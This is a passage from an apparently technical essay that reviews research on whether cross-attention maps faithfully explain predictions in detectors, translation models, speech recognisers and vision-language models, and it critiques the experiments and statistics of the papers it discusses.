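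EIVE had the best insertion score on three detectors and the second best on the other two. It had the best deletion score only on DETR, though the differences elsewhere were small. When Xiang and colleagues measured the position of the predicted box instead of the class, EIVE had the best insertion score on all five detectors. EIVE took 0.04 to 0.08 seconds per object, compared with about 0.2 seconds for ODAM, 18 to 56 seconds for D-RISE, and more than a minute for VPS.

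These are good results for maps that take almost no computation. But Xiang and colleagues don't report scores for a random map or for a filled-in copy of the predicted box. The filled-in box would be a useful control because insertion scores may be higher for any map that uncovers the whole object before the background, and most of EIVE's brightness lies inside the box. They also tested only correct detections and used the true box and class to pick the object query.

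Xiang and colleagues also checked whether each map's brightest point lay on the object. For DETR, it did in 85% of cases with EIVE and 28% with VPS, but VPS had a slightly better insertion score. For DINO, it did more often with ODAM than with EIVE (82% against 73%), but EIVE had the better insertion score. So a method can place the brightest point on the object more often without producing more faithful maps, at least as measured by insertion.

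Xiang and colleagues also tested how much the fusion adds. With only the last layer's map, DETR's insertion score was 0.224 and its deletion score 0.740, compared with 0.229 and 0.730 for all six layers. Two layers did slightly worse than one. The last layer's map alone still beat ODAM and D-RISE on both tests, so most of EIVE's success on DETR comes from the raw cross-attention weights. For this detector, one layer seems to represent all six almost as well as the fused map does. The two averages had a clearer effect on the map's appearance. On Deformable DETR, they raised the share of brightness inside the true box to 92%, from 75% with a simple mean over layers, but the researchers give no insertion or deletion scores for that comparison.

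Xiang and colleagues also use the last layer's map to analyse DETR's mistakes. In three photographs, a query produced a nearly perfect box around a person but predicted "bed". Its map covered a quilt, pillows or a wooden board as well as the person, whereas the maps for correct predictions stayed on the body. They conclude that the surrounding objects caused the errors. This is plausible, and erasing those objects and running DETR again would test it. Without that test, the extra attention could just as well be a result of the mistake, because an earlier layer may already have favoured "bed" and later layers may then have attended to bedding.

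Training can also make attention stay on the object. Xiang and colleagues added a penalty for attention far from the true box. In DAB-DETR, trained at a low resolution, this raised the share of brightness inside the box from 74% to 84%, while average precision barely changed, from 35.7 to 35.9. Insertion scores improved from 0.183 to 0.208. After such training, a map that fits the object partly reflects the penalty, so it is even weaker evidence of what the detector relied on.

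### A test against crystal structures

Human tracings are a poor reference because a model may correctly rely on only a small part of an object. In biology, a physical measurement can replace them. A T cell recognises an infected cell when its receptor binds to a peptide, a short protein fragment on the infected cell's surface. TULIP, an encoder-decoder model, predicts whether a receptor and peptide will bind. Separate encoders process the peptide and two loops of the receptor, and cross-attention takes queries from the peptide and keys and values from the loops.

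Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Attention Interaction in Transformers for Interpreting TCR-pMHC Binding*, wanted to know which amino acids mattered in both the peptide and the T-cell receptor loops. A cross-attention map can't show this for the peptide, because the weights for each peptide position add up to 1. The map shows how a position divides its attention over the loops, but not whether that position matters to the prediction.

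Like the method of Chefer and colleagues, QCAI starts by multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, setting negative products to zero, and averaging over heads. It then gives each position in a receptor loop the highest score that position receives from any peptide position. For the peptide, QCAI tries to recover the queries from the scores by dividing out the keys. This derivation ignores softmax and treats an entry-by-entry product as a matrix product, although the two are not equivalent, so the peptide scores are best regarded as a rule of thumb that needs experimental support.

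When several layers have cross-attention, QCAI keeps the highest score from any of them. A position with 0.79 in one layer and 0.01 in the next would score 0.79 under QCAI and 0.19 under EIVE. Li and colleagues found that taking the highest score worked better than averaging for one loop and about equally well for the other loop and the peptide. The two methods make opposite choices, which shows how much a combined map depends on what its designer considers important.

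To validate QCAI, the researchers measured how close each amino acid was to its binding partner in 274 crystal structures of receptors bound to peptides. They counted amino acids within a few ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) as contacts and tested whether QCAI ranked these above non-contacts. They used the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random contact gets a higher score than a random non-contact. QCAI reached 0.55 for each loop and 0.60 for the peptide. This was better than the seven other methods they tried, but guessing gives 0.50.

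QCAI may also be close to chance on another of Li and colleagues' measures, although the reported results look much stronger. They report that 74% to 79% of the top-scoring quarter of positions were also among the nearest quarter, which is hard to reconcile with an area of 0.55. The hit rate also falls to 55–57% when they use the top half, although for a random ranking it should rise from 25% to 50%. The numbers would make sense if "top 25%" actually meant everything above the 25th percentile, because a random ranking would then score about 75% and 50%.

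Crystal structures are more objective than tracings, but they show where the molecules touch rather than what TULIP used. The model learned from sequences and may rely on patterns elsewhere in the loops. If so, a map that correctly showed what it used would match the crystal structures badly. Li and colleagues therefore also replaced the highest-scoring amino acids with padding. QCAI produced the largest change in log-odds for both loops and the peptide. It also produced the largest average drop in confidence for the peptide and one loop, though by a margin of only 0.001 in each case. For the other loop, its drop was the smallest of all eight methods (0.014, against 0.022 for rollout).

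Li and colleagues ran the competing attention-based methods only on TULIP's self-attention layers, on the grounds that those methods don't support cross-attention. They left out the method of Chefer and colleagues, which does support it, and did not try a plain average of the cross-attention weights. QCAI's small lead could therefore come from how it combines heads and layers, or from being the only method tested that used cross-attention.

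## Does the retrieved content decide the output?

Suppose a model is translating a German speech that opens with "Meine Damen und Herren" and has so far written "ladies and". Its attention map for the next word puts 0.95 of the weight on the correct source word, "Herren", which is German for "gentlemen". Every head shows the same pattern, and the value vector at that position is long. But the prefix alone gives "gentlemen" a score 8 points above the only rival, and the vector retrieved from "Herren" adds half a point. The map accurately shows where the model attended, but the retrieved vector only raised the probability of "gentlemen" from 0.9997 to 0.9998.

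The retrieved content may not decide the output, because the residual connection adds the retrieved vector to what the decoder already holds, including information from the prefix. The feed-forward networks also add expectations learned in training. In a detector, for example, an object query that usually predicts large boxes near the centre has that bias for every image. The attention map doesn't show these influences, because its weights add up to 1 over the encoder positions alone. At best, it shows which part of the input the decoder used. Determining how much the input mattered at all requires a measurement that includes the prefix.

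### Relevance propagation

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, divided the credit for each translated word between source and prefix. Their method works backwards through the network:

1. Take the score of the word the model ranks first and call it 1.
2. Divide each number's credit among the numbers it was computed from, in proportion to how much each one raised it. If three inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2, they get three quarters, one quarter and nothing.
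3. At each cross-attention step, pass part of the credit to the encoder's vectors and the rest further down the decoder.
4. Trace the encoder's part back to the source words and the decoder's part back to the prefix, and add up each group.

The two totals are the source share and the prefix share, and they always add up to 1. Softmax doesn't fit the simple rule in step 2, so Voita and colleagues use a linear approximation there. They also tried counting negative contributions but dropped the idea because the resulting maps looked unreasonable to them, so the method depends partly on their judgment of what a plausible map looks like.

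They applied it to English–French Transformers, averaging over 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length. The first word has a source share of 1, since there is no prefix yet. The share then falls through the sentence and drops sharply at the end-of-sentence marker, which makes sense because a longer prefix narrows down what can follow. Models trained on more sentence pairs relied more on the source.

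When the researchers replaced the prefix with unrelated French text, the source share fell at every position, even after a single wrong word. Ordinary training always supplies a correct prefix, so a model may learn to rely on it too much. The source share stayed higher under random prefixes in a model also trained on its own translations, and in one trained with 10% of the prefix words replaced at random.

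The source's end marker received more credit than any other source token, which is hard to reconcile with the null tokens found in other translation models. Relevance propagation also passes credit through softmax, so a position may receive credit for taking weight away from others, even if its value is nearly empty. The studies also used different models and languages.

### ALTI+

*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) introduced ALTI+, which compares vectors instead of passing scores backwards. After cross-attention, the decoder's new vector is the sum of its old vector and one contribution per encoder position. ALTI+ measures the distance between each part and the sum by adding the absolute differences between their entries. It subtracts that distance from the length of the sum, measured the same way, and sets negative results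 to zero.

In the worked example, the old vector was (3, −1) and the new one (4.05, −0.57), which has a length of 4.62 by this measure. Leaving out the rescaling step, which ALTI+ does take into account, the shares are:

| Part of the sum | Vector | Distance from the sum | Length minus distance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder's old vector | (3, −1) | 1.48 | 3.14 | 76% |
| A | (0.98, 0) | 3.64 | 0.98 | 24% |
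| B | (0, 0.36) | 4.98 | 0 | 0% |
| E | (0.07, 0.07) | 4.62 | 0 | 0% |

The attention map for this step gives 67% of the weight to the end marker E. ALTI+ attributes none of the result to E and three quarters of it to something the map doesn't show.

From the second layer on, the decoder's old vector already contains material from the source, so ALTI+ multiplies the shares through the layers. If every layer and position had this split of 24% from the source and 76% from the old vector, the source share would be 24% after one layer, 42% after two and 81% after six. ALTI+ also traces the encoder's vectors back to the input words. In a German–English model, 41% of an encoder vector came from its own word, far more than the roughly 10% that Brunner and colleagues estimated for BERT. Some of that gap probably comes from differences between the measures.

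In almost every layer, the decoder's old vector had a larger share when more weight fell on the end marker, which supports the idea that attending to the marker is a way to shut out the source. The shares also vary with the kind of word. In a multilingual model, predicting "for" relied on the preceding "thanks", and predicting "Williams" relied on "Mr.". Similarly, in Ferrando and Costa-jussà's earlier noise experiments, the model wrote the rare surname "Burtone" in three pieces. The first piece came almost entirely from the source, while later pieces also relied on those already written.

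The multilingual model's source share was much lower when it translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish. Ferrando and colleagues suspect that a prefix in a language the model handles poorly affects the model much as a corrupted prefix would, though they say this needs more research.

ALTI+ stops at the decoder's last vector, before the model turns it into probabilities, so it gives the same shares for "gentlemen" and every rejected word. Relevance propagation starts from one word's score, but neither method measures what would happen without the source. In the opening example, the source could supply a quarter of the final vector without changing which word the model chooses.

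### Hallucinated translations

If retrieved content ever fails to decide the output, it should do so in hallucinations, which are fluent outputs that the input doesn't support. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a German sentence about moving into the rooms, opening the windows and admiring the view, which the model translated as "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

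Ferrando and colleagues provoked hallucinations by inserting an unknown-word token into the prefix, and the source share fell sharply. But tampering with the prefix may itself increase the prefix's influence, so this is weak evidence about mistakes a model makes unprompted. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) studied naturally occurring hallucinations in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*. They used data from earlier researchers, who had picked out 3,415 suspicious translations from 1.8 million German–English ones. Professional annotators checked these and identified about 300 as hallucinations.

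Dale and colleagues flagged translations with a low average source share under ALTI+. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the translations that had nothing to do with the source, 67.4% of the flagged translations were unrelated to it. Flagging translations with a low model probability instead gave 31.0%. But for hallucinations of all kinds, source share gave 12.5%, slightly worse than probability at 13.9%.

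Guerreiro and colleagues used the shape of the attention map instead. They averaged the last layer's weights over all heads and output words, which gives one total per source token, and measured how far these totals were from being equal. With four tokens and totals of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the distance is 0.6, because 0.6 of the weight would have to move to make them equal. If this distance was not extreme, they compared the totals with those of good translations of similar length. The table shows how often each method ranks a hallucination above another translation, in percent, where guessing gives 50:

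| Method | All kinds | Fully detached | Partly detached | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 83.4 | 95.6 | 80.2 | 71.1 |
| Source share (ALTI+) | 84.3 | 98.2 | 73.8 | 71.4 |
| Shape of the attention map | 87.2 | 96.6 | 78.9 | 85.7 |
| Separate model comparing meanings | 91.7 | 98.9 | 89.7 | 84.6 |

Attention maps clearly contain information about whether a translation went wrong, but they are a poor guide to any single translation. When the detector based on these maps is set to catch 90% of hallucinations, it also flags 48% of the other translations. It misses cases where the model copies the German sentence, because the map then shows the usual diagonal. That map is arguably accurate, since the model did take its words from the source and only failed to translate them.

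Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, found that a low source share is not a general sign of hallucination. They left the prefix alone and altered the source by misspelling or capitalising words or inserting a token. This produced 2,200 hallucinations in English-to-Chinese translation. For example, the model translated a sentence about the group Republicans Abroad, with a few letters missing, as a notice about administrators' right to delete comments. The source share, measured by relevance propagation, was slightly higher in these hallucinations than in normal translations, by about 0.1. The end marker's share hardly differed (10.8% against 11.2%).

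The hallucinations did differ in how relevance shifted across the source. In a normal translation, different source words matter for each new output word, but in the hallucinations the same few source words, mostly near the beginning, mattered throughout. A small classifier trained on these patterns scored 91.4 on natural hallucinations from German into English and 96.5 from English into Chinese, by the same measure as in the table. With attention weights instead of relevance, it scored 70.1 and 68.6.

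The two findings could both be right, since Dale and Xu used different measures, languages and kinds of hallucination. A very low source share is a good sign that a translation is detached from its source, but a high share is weaker evidence that the translation follows it, because the source can cause the decoder to produce a memorised text without guiding the choice of each word.

### Speech recognisers that hear words in noise

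Whisper is a good test case because its decoder gets audio only through cross-attention. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) report that the small version produced text for 72.6% of recordings without speech, and the large version for 86.9%. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) found that certain phrases recur across different sounds. The wording must therefore come largely from what the model learned in training.

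The encoder's output still evidently affects whether Whisper writes anything, even if it doesn't determine the words. When Aparin and colleagues shifted the encoder's activations away from a pattern associated with hallucination, the rates fell to 14.1% and 27.3%, with little harm to the transcription of real speech. *Calm-Whisper* targeted self-attention heads in the decoder instead, and cut hallucinated output by more than 80%.

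Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, trained simple classifiers on the decoder's vectors after it had finished writing. From layer 10 to layer 28, the classifiers distinguished speech from non-speech without error, although Whisper had written coherent words for both. The decoder seems to have retrieved the right information without using it. But the classifiers may have been detecting the stock phrases, since the text was already in the prefix. As evidence against this explanation, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, found that on real speech, decoder vectors reveal hallucinations better than the text does.

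Glazer and colleagues also directly tested the effect of expectation, with 700 synthetic sentences in which the speaker says an unlikely word, such as "white lice" where one would expect "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 cases and Qwen2-Audio in 251. Qwen2-Audio has the same encoder, but its decoder is a language model that has no cross-attention and processes the audio vectors through self-attention. The decoders also differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't show that cross-attention protects against this error.

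Replacing activations in one of Whisper's components with those from white noise often restored the spoken word to the transcript. This worked in 130 of the 153 cases for encoder components and in 126 for decoder components. Trying every component made it more likely that one would work, but the encoder result is still surprising. It suggests that the encoder's vector for the moment when "lice" is spoken may already lean towards "rice". If so, the retrieved content would decide the output, and the transcript would be wrong even though the attention map highlighted the right moment.

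Cross-attention itself seems to cause another kind of failure, in which Whisper repeats a phrase, sometimes hundreds of times. On 102 recordings prone to this, Glazer and colleagues replaced the output of one decoder component at a time with its output for a clean recording. Replacing cross-attention in layer 23 stopped 76% of the loops, while replacing self-attention or feed-forward steps had no measurable effect. So the prefix is not always the cause when the output departs from the audio. *NPUsper* (2026), a version of Whisper for phones, uses this link between attention and errors by stopping text generation when the last layer's cross-attention moves backwards in time.

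### Answering from expectation instead of the image

Models that answer questions about pictures show the same conflict. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) altered familiar images, for instance by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo on a shoe, and asked leading models of early 2025 to count the altered features. The models were right 17% of the time on average. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, so the background was helping to prompt the expected answer. An attention map that highlights the shoe could still be faithful, because the shoe did lead the model to answer "three", but the model recognized the shoe instead of counting its stripes. Most such models process images through self-attention rather than cross-attention, and newer ones may well do better.

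A model's expectations don't always determine its answer. In *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), models asked for the colour of "this" object were right more than 80% of the time, even when the picture showed an unusual colour. When asked what colour most such objects are, they often gave the unusual colour from the picture.

*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that deeper layers put more attention on the relevant part of an image than on the rest, whether or not the answer is right. *FADE* (2026) offers an explanation based on how far each component pushed the model towards the correct answer. Attention contributed +1.2 on average when the model was right and +0.8 when it was wrong, while the feed-forward networks in layers 16 to 22 contributed +8.4 and −3.5 respectively. On these numbers, attention retrieved useful evidence in both cases, but learned expectations overrode it when the model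 was wrong. However, *FADE*'s measurements cover only 10 wrong answers, and the attention in both papers is probably self-attention rather than cross-attention.

Llama 3.2 uses cross-attention for images in layers spaced evenly through its language model, according to *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025). *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) switched off cross-attention in some of these layers in the 90-billion-parameter version. The model kept its full performance on questions about images when only the cross-attention between layers 10 and 65 was left on. It kept 39.5% of that performance with only the cross-attention outside that range, and some of this may come from questions it can answer without the picture. The answers therefore depend heavily on retrieved content, but a map from a layer outside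 that range would show retrieval that the model could mostly do without.

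## Would a different map have given the same decision?

Suppose a head reads three encoder positions with the value vectors (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2). If it puts all its weight on the third position, it retrieves (2, 2). If it puts half on each of the first two, it retrieves 0.5 × (4, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 4), which is also (2, 2). The decoder receives the same vector and produces the same word, although the two attention maps put their weight on entirely different positions.

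On long inputs, there are always other attention maps that give the same result. The weights over a sentence of 100 tokens must add up to 1, so 99 of them are free to vary. If each of the head's values has 64 numbers, its result also has 64, which leaves at least 35 independent ways to shift the weights without changing the result. In DETR, where each head returns 32 numbers from 950 cells, there are at least 917. So if the fifth premise means that every other map would have changed the output, it is false for purely mathematical reasons.

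How much the weights can change without changing the output depends on the values. If the head in the example puts all its weight on the first position, it retrieves (4, 0). No other weights can produce that vector, because it isn't a blend of the other two values. The premise is therefore closest to true when the heavily weighted position holds something that the other positions don't.

A decision is also easier to preserve than a vector. A classifier that chooses between "positive" and "negative" reduces the retrieved vector to a single number, and many different vectors give the same number.

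### Very different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested how much the attention weights of trained networks can change while the decision stays the same. The networks, each with a recurrent encoder and one attention layer, classified texts, answered questions or judged whether one sentence follows from another. Jain and Wallace did not test translation or any model with a Transformer decoder.

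Jain and Wallace give the example of a film review that contains the phrase "what a waste of time". The attention map highlights "waste", and the network scores the review at 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. They found other weights that highlighted "was" instead and gave the same score. Shuffling the original weights at random typically changed the score by only 0.006.

For every test text, Jain and Wallace searched for alternative attention weights that were as different as possible from the original ones without moving the prediction by more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical maps and 0.69 for maps that don't overlap. In many texts, the difference came close to the maximum. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where changing the weights changed the prediction.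 Jain and Wallace think that a few telling words determine the diagnosis in these records.

They also compared the weights with gradients, using Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs of words in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 0.4 means the two rankings agree on 70% of pairs. Across tasks and predicted classes, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the recurrent networks and from 0.48 to 0.84 for simpler networks that process each word separately before averaging. The simpler networks also use attention, so much of the disagreement probably comes from the recurrent encoder, which lets every word influence every position. Jain and Wallace suspect this too.

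The comparison with gradients is the weaker part of Jain and Wallace's case. A long text contains hundreds of words with weights near zero, and their order affects τ as much as the order of the important words. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but point out that gradients and leave-one-out scores, which should suffer from it too, agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports a more basic objection from later work. Using agreement as a test assumes that one of the methods is nearly right, yet many such methods agree little with one another. The experiments with altered weights avoid this objection because they need no reference method.

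### Removing the brightest positions

The altered weights show that other maps could have produced the same prediction, but not whether the positions with the largest weights mattered. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested this on networks that sort reviews and questions into five or ten classes. In one of these networks, a recurrent one with attention over sentences, they set the largest weight to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1. The predicted class changed in only about 9% to 14% of documents, depending on the dataset. Setting a random sentence's weight to zero changed it even less often, so the weights were better than chance at identifying important sentences.

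Redundancy probably explains part of this result. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it. Serrano and Smith therefore removed more and more positions, starting with the largest attention weight, until the class changed, then did the same in the order given by gradients. If the gradient order changes the class with fewer removals, the attention weights did not rank the most important positions first. In all 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did.

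The outcome depended strongly on the encoder. When a convolutional encoder let each word's vector draw on only two neighbours on either side, the class changed after far fewer removals than with a recurrent encoder. With no encoder, it changed even sooner, and the attention weights ranked words about as well as gradients did, or better. This fits the better agreement that Jain and Wallace found in their simpler networks, and Tutek and Šnajder's later finding that shuffling the weights does more harm when training keeps each position close to its own word.

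If the encoder has spread the evidence for "sport" over every position, it makes little difference to the decision which position the head attends to. In that case, the fifth premise fails because the second premise fails.

Serrano and Smith warn that their test may not work for translation. With thousands of possible output words, almost any change to the attention weights might change the word chosen, so a changed word would be too crude a sign of importance. They also did not test the multi-head attention that Transformers use.

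### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights did not come from any model. A network computes its weights with parameters learned together with the encoder and the output layer. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights for each text separately. An average film review in their data has 179 words, and the network reduces them to one number, so it is unsurprising that some other combination of weights gives the same number.

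Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests that take the rest of the model into account, and ran them on recurrent networks with two-way classification tasks.

The simplest test is to check whether a task needs attention at all. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained networks with equal attention weights on all words and compared their F1 scores with those of networks that learned the weights. Equal weights lowered the score by 6.9 points for diabetes, 3.9 for anaemia and 2.3 for film reviews, but by less than one point for the sentiment of single sentences and for two sets of news and newsgroup topics. They wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and dropped the two topic tasks. Some of Jain and Wallace's evidence therefore comes from networks whose learned attention weights had little effect on the F1 score.

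Another test measures how much the weights vary by chance. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same network eight times from different random starting points. The maps stayed much the same for sentence sentiment but varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for these patients less remarkable. This variation is also a reason for caution about the maps, because if retraining the network gives a different map and much the same predictions, the original map reflects that particular network more than the task.

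For the remaining tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second network to make the same predictions as the original with different attention weights. Unlike Jain and Wallace's alternatives, its weights came from one consistent model. On each of four tasks, it matched the original's F1 score while its weights differed by 0.41 to 0.51, out of a maximum of 0.69. For film reviews, the difference could reach 0.62 without lowering F1. So a complete model can make nearly the same predictions with very different maps. More generally, developers can train models whose maps understate how much the models rely on certain inputs.

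They then checked whether the two sets of weights were equally informative about the words themselves. They gave the weights to a simple network that sees each word without its context and trained it to do the same tasks. The table shows its F1 scores:

| Weights used by the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 40.4 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 86.3 |
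| Its own, learned in training | 69.9 | 92.0 | 81.7 | 88.8 |
| From the original network | 75.3 | 93.1 | 82.4 | 90.5 |
| From the network trained to differ | 50.3 | 93.2 | 59.2 | 70.0 |

The simple network did better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself, and on three of the four tasks it did much worse with the alternative weights. The original network evidently puts its weight on words that are informative on their own, such as "waste" rather than "was". Its map is therefore a better guide to the text than a map from the network trained to differ.

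That doesn't settle which map is more faithful to its own model. For film reviews, the network trained to produce a different map predicted as accurately as the original, so its weights must have worked well with its own encoder. The encoder may have moved information about "waste" to the position of "was". In that case, the map correctly shows which position the network read, but fails the test because that position no longer represents the word "was".

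Jain and Wallace disagree with Wiegreffe and Pinter less than their papers' titles suggest. Jain and Wallace had already noted that a prediction may have several plausible explanations, and that their networks might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that alternative weights exist in some tasks and warn against treating a map as the only true explanation of a prediction. Chaszczewicz still described the debate as open in 2023.

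### Weights that depend on a second text

Most of these experiments used classifiers that read a single text. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, point out that the query in such a classifier is the same for every text. Each word's score then depends only on that word's vector, so attention works like a scaling factor on each word. In a translation model's cross-attention, the query changes with every output word. The encoder runs only once, so it can't scale the input words in advance to suit each output word.

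Vashishth and colleagues altered the weights of recurrent networks on several kinds of task. The table shows accuracy in percent for the first two tasks and BLEU for the two translation tasks:

| Task | Original weights | Shuffled after training | Equal during training and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 90.7 | 85.6 | 89.9 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 75.7 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
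| Translating picture captions | 31.3 | 1.6 | 20.9 |
| Translating news commentary | 12.6 | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Shuffling the attention weights barely affects the sentiment classifier but destroys the translations. So the translation model needs suitable weights, and results from text classifiers are a poor guide to how it behaves.

The row about pairs of sentences doesn't show whether the original weights picked out sensible words, because the score would have collapsed either way. In that network, the classifier receives only a blend of the first sentence's vectors, and the second sentence affects only the weights. Making the weights equal therefore removes all information about the second sentence, and the resulting 33.9% is about what guessing among three answers would give.

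In translation, equal weights still give the decoder an average of the source sentence, which is enough to keep two thirds of the original score on short captions. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the weights instead, they did so at every step, so an early mistake also spoiled the prefix for all later words. The near-zero scores that followed show that the translator needs good weights overall, but they don't show that the map for one word explains that word.

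Vashishth and colleagues also asked annotators whether the three words with the largest weights were relevant to the prediction. With the original weights, the annotators said yes for 84% of film reviews and 98.5% of simple questions about short stories. When the researchers shuffled the weights, accuracy fell from 91% to 84% on the film reviews and from 98% to 24% on the questions. The annotators' judgments measure plausibility, and the film review classifier mostly didn't need plausible weights to predict correctly.

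### One translated word at a time

To test whether the weights explain individual words, researchers have to change them for one word and keep the prefix the same. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, did this with a recurrent German-English translator whose decoder attends to the encoder's vectors. At each of the roughly 139,000 tokens in the translated test set, they changed the weights, checked whether the decoder still chose the same word, and restored the original weights before moving on.

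They counted function words, such as "the" and "is", separately from content words, such as "world" and "planet". The table shows how often the word stayed the same:

| Change to the weights | Function words | Content words |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, with a different position on top | 33% | 6% |
| All equal | 53% | 11% |
| Largest weight removed | 52% | 15% |
| Unchanged under at least one of these three | 68% | 21% |
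| All weight on the top position | 71% | 83% |
| Top weight kept, the rest shared equally | 86% | 86% |
| All weights set to zero | 9% | 0% |

Critics of attention maps can cite the 68% and 21% figures. Function words made up about two thirds of the output, so roughly half of all the words stayed the same under at least one change that contradicted the original map. In one example, the translator writes "accessible" with most of its attention weight on "verfügbar", the German word for it. It still writes "accessible" when "verfügbar" gets no weight and "alle" ("everyone") gets the most. Moradi and colleagues tried only three kinds of contrary weights, so a thorough search would find more such cases.

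Defenders of attention maps can point to the content words, which are usually the ones people want explained. Of these, 79% changed under all three kinds of contrary weights, and 83% stayed the same when only the position with the most weight was kept. So for most content words, that position was enough to produce the word, and moving weight away from it usually changed the word.

The function words seem to survive mainly because the prefix predicts them, which is a failure of the fourth premise. The "'t" in words like "don't" stayed the same in 96% of cases and the marker that ends the translation in 94%. The content words that survived most often include "bit" (88%) and "course" (87%), presumably in phrases such as "a little bit" and "of course". However, the prefix was rarely enough by itself. With all weights at zero, only 9% of function words survived, all of them commas. Most function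 words apparently needed something from the source, though it often didn't matter which position supplied it. (A vector of zeros may also have confused a decoder that had never received one in training.)

The "accessible" example may have more to do with the second premise. In the German sentence, "alle" comes directly before "verfügbar", and a recurrent encoder can carry information about one word into the vector for the next. With the altered map, the decoder may therefore have retrieved information about "verfügbar" from the position labelled "alle".

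The three contrary changes also differ in how much they contradict the map. Equal weights over a ten-word sentence still leave 10% of the weight on the original top word. Removing the largest weight may shift the emphasis to another word that already had a high weight in the map. As Moradi and colleagues say, the 68% and 21% are lower bounds on how many output words stay the same under some change of weights, but they may overstate how many would stay the same under weights that truly conflict with the map.

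The decoder's decision to end a sentence is almost independent of where the attention falls. Moradi and colleagues suggest that it comes from parts of the decoder that keep track of length. An attention map is therefore a poor tool for finding out why a translation stops too early.

In a follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021) turned this approach into a measure of faithfulness. They disturb the weights that are crucial for a word and check whether the word changes, as it should if the map is faithful. They also found a training objective that improved faithfulness without reducing translation quality. Training therefore partly determines how closely an output depends on its map, and results from one translation model may not hold for another with the same architecture.

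### Transformer decoders

No one seems to have run the word-by-word experiment on a Transformer yet. It would be harder to design, because a Transformer has dozens of sets of attention weights per output word. If the experiment changes only one set, the other heads can still supply the same information, but changing every set gives each layer vectors unlike those it was trained on.

Coarser experiments suggest that Transformer translators depend on their cross-attention weights. Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights of a trained Transformer in more and more layers. The damage was greatest when they shuffled cross-attention or the first decoder layer. They say this almost stops information flowing from the encoder, but a shuffled head still retrieves plenty of information from the wrong source positions. Neither this experiment nor the later ones that replaced cross-attention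 weights with scores from explanation methods show how many different maps would have left a particular output word unchanged.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà argue that the early criticism of attention maps doesn't settle the question for translation, because it mainly concerned models such as BERT and GPT-2. That is inaccurate, since both Jain and Wallace and, separately, Serrano and Smith used recurrent networks, but the point that cross-attention needs its own tests is fair. They cite one study of Transformer translators in which removing cross-attention heads did more harm than removing other heads, and another in which fixed patterns replaced the encoder's self-attention weights without harming translation. So evidence that the weights are interchangeable in one part of a Transformer may not apply to another part.

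Maps from their own translator can differ harmlessly. The null token varied between training runs, so the bright spot for a word like "gentlemen" could move from the end marker to the full stop, but in either place it would mean that the head retrieved almost nothing. Two different-looking maps can therefore support the same explanation if the reader also knows the lengths of the values.

The main recent reassessment of cross-attention in Transformer decoders is *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025), which took up Jain and Wallace's question about gradients. It found correlations of 0.49 to 0.63 between cross-attention and audio saliency. These are higher than the 0.08 to 0.47 for recurrent classifiers, but the two ranges are not comparable because they use different measures. Papi and colleagues used Pearson's correlation, which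 depends on the size of the scores, because a rank correlation is too sensitive to the arbitrary order of positions that hardly matter. They did not alter any attention weights, so their results don't show whether another map would have given the same transcript.

### Does an explanation have to be the only one?

Jain and Wallace argue that the words "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the same negative score. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention provides an explanation, but not necessarily the only one. Who is right depends on what the explanation is meant to show.

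Alternative maps don't matter if the question is where the decoder got the vector it used. When the head in the opening example puts all its weight on the third position, the vector (2, 2) comes from that position. The other map would have given the same result, but the decoder didn't use it.

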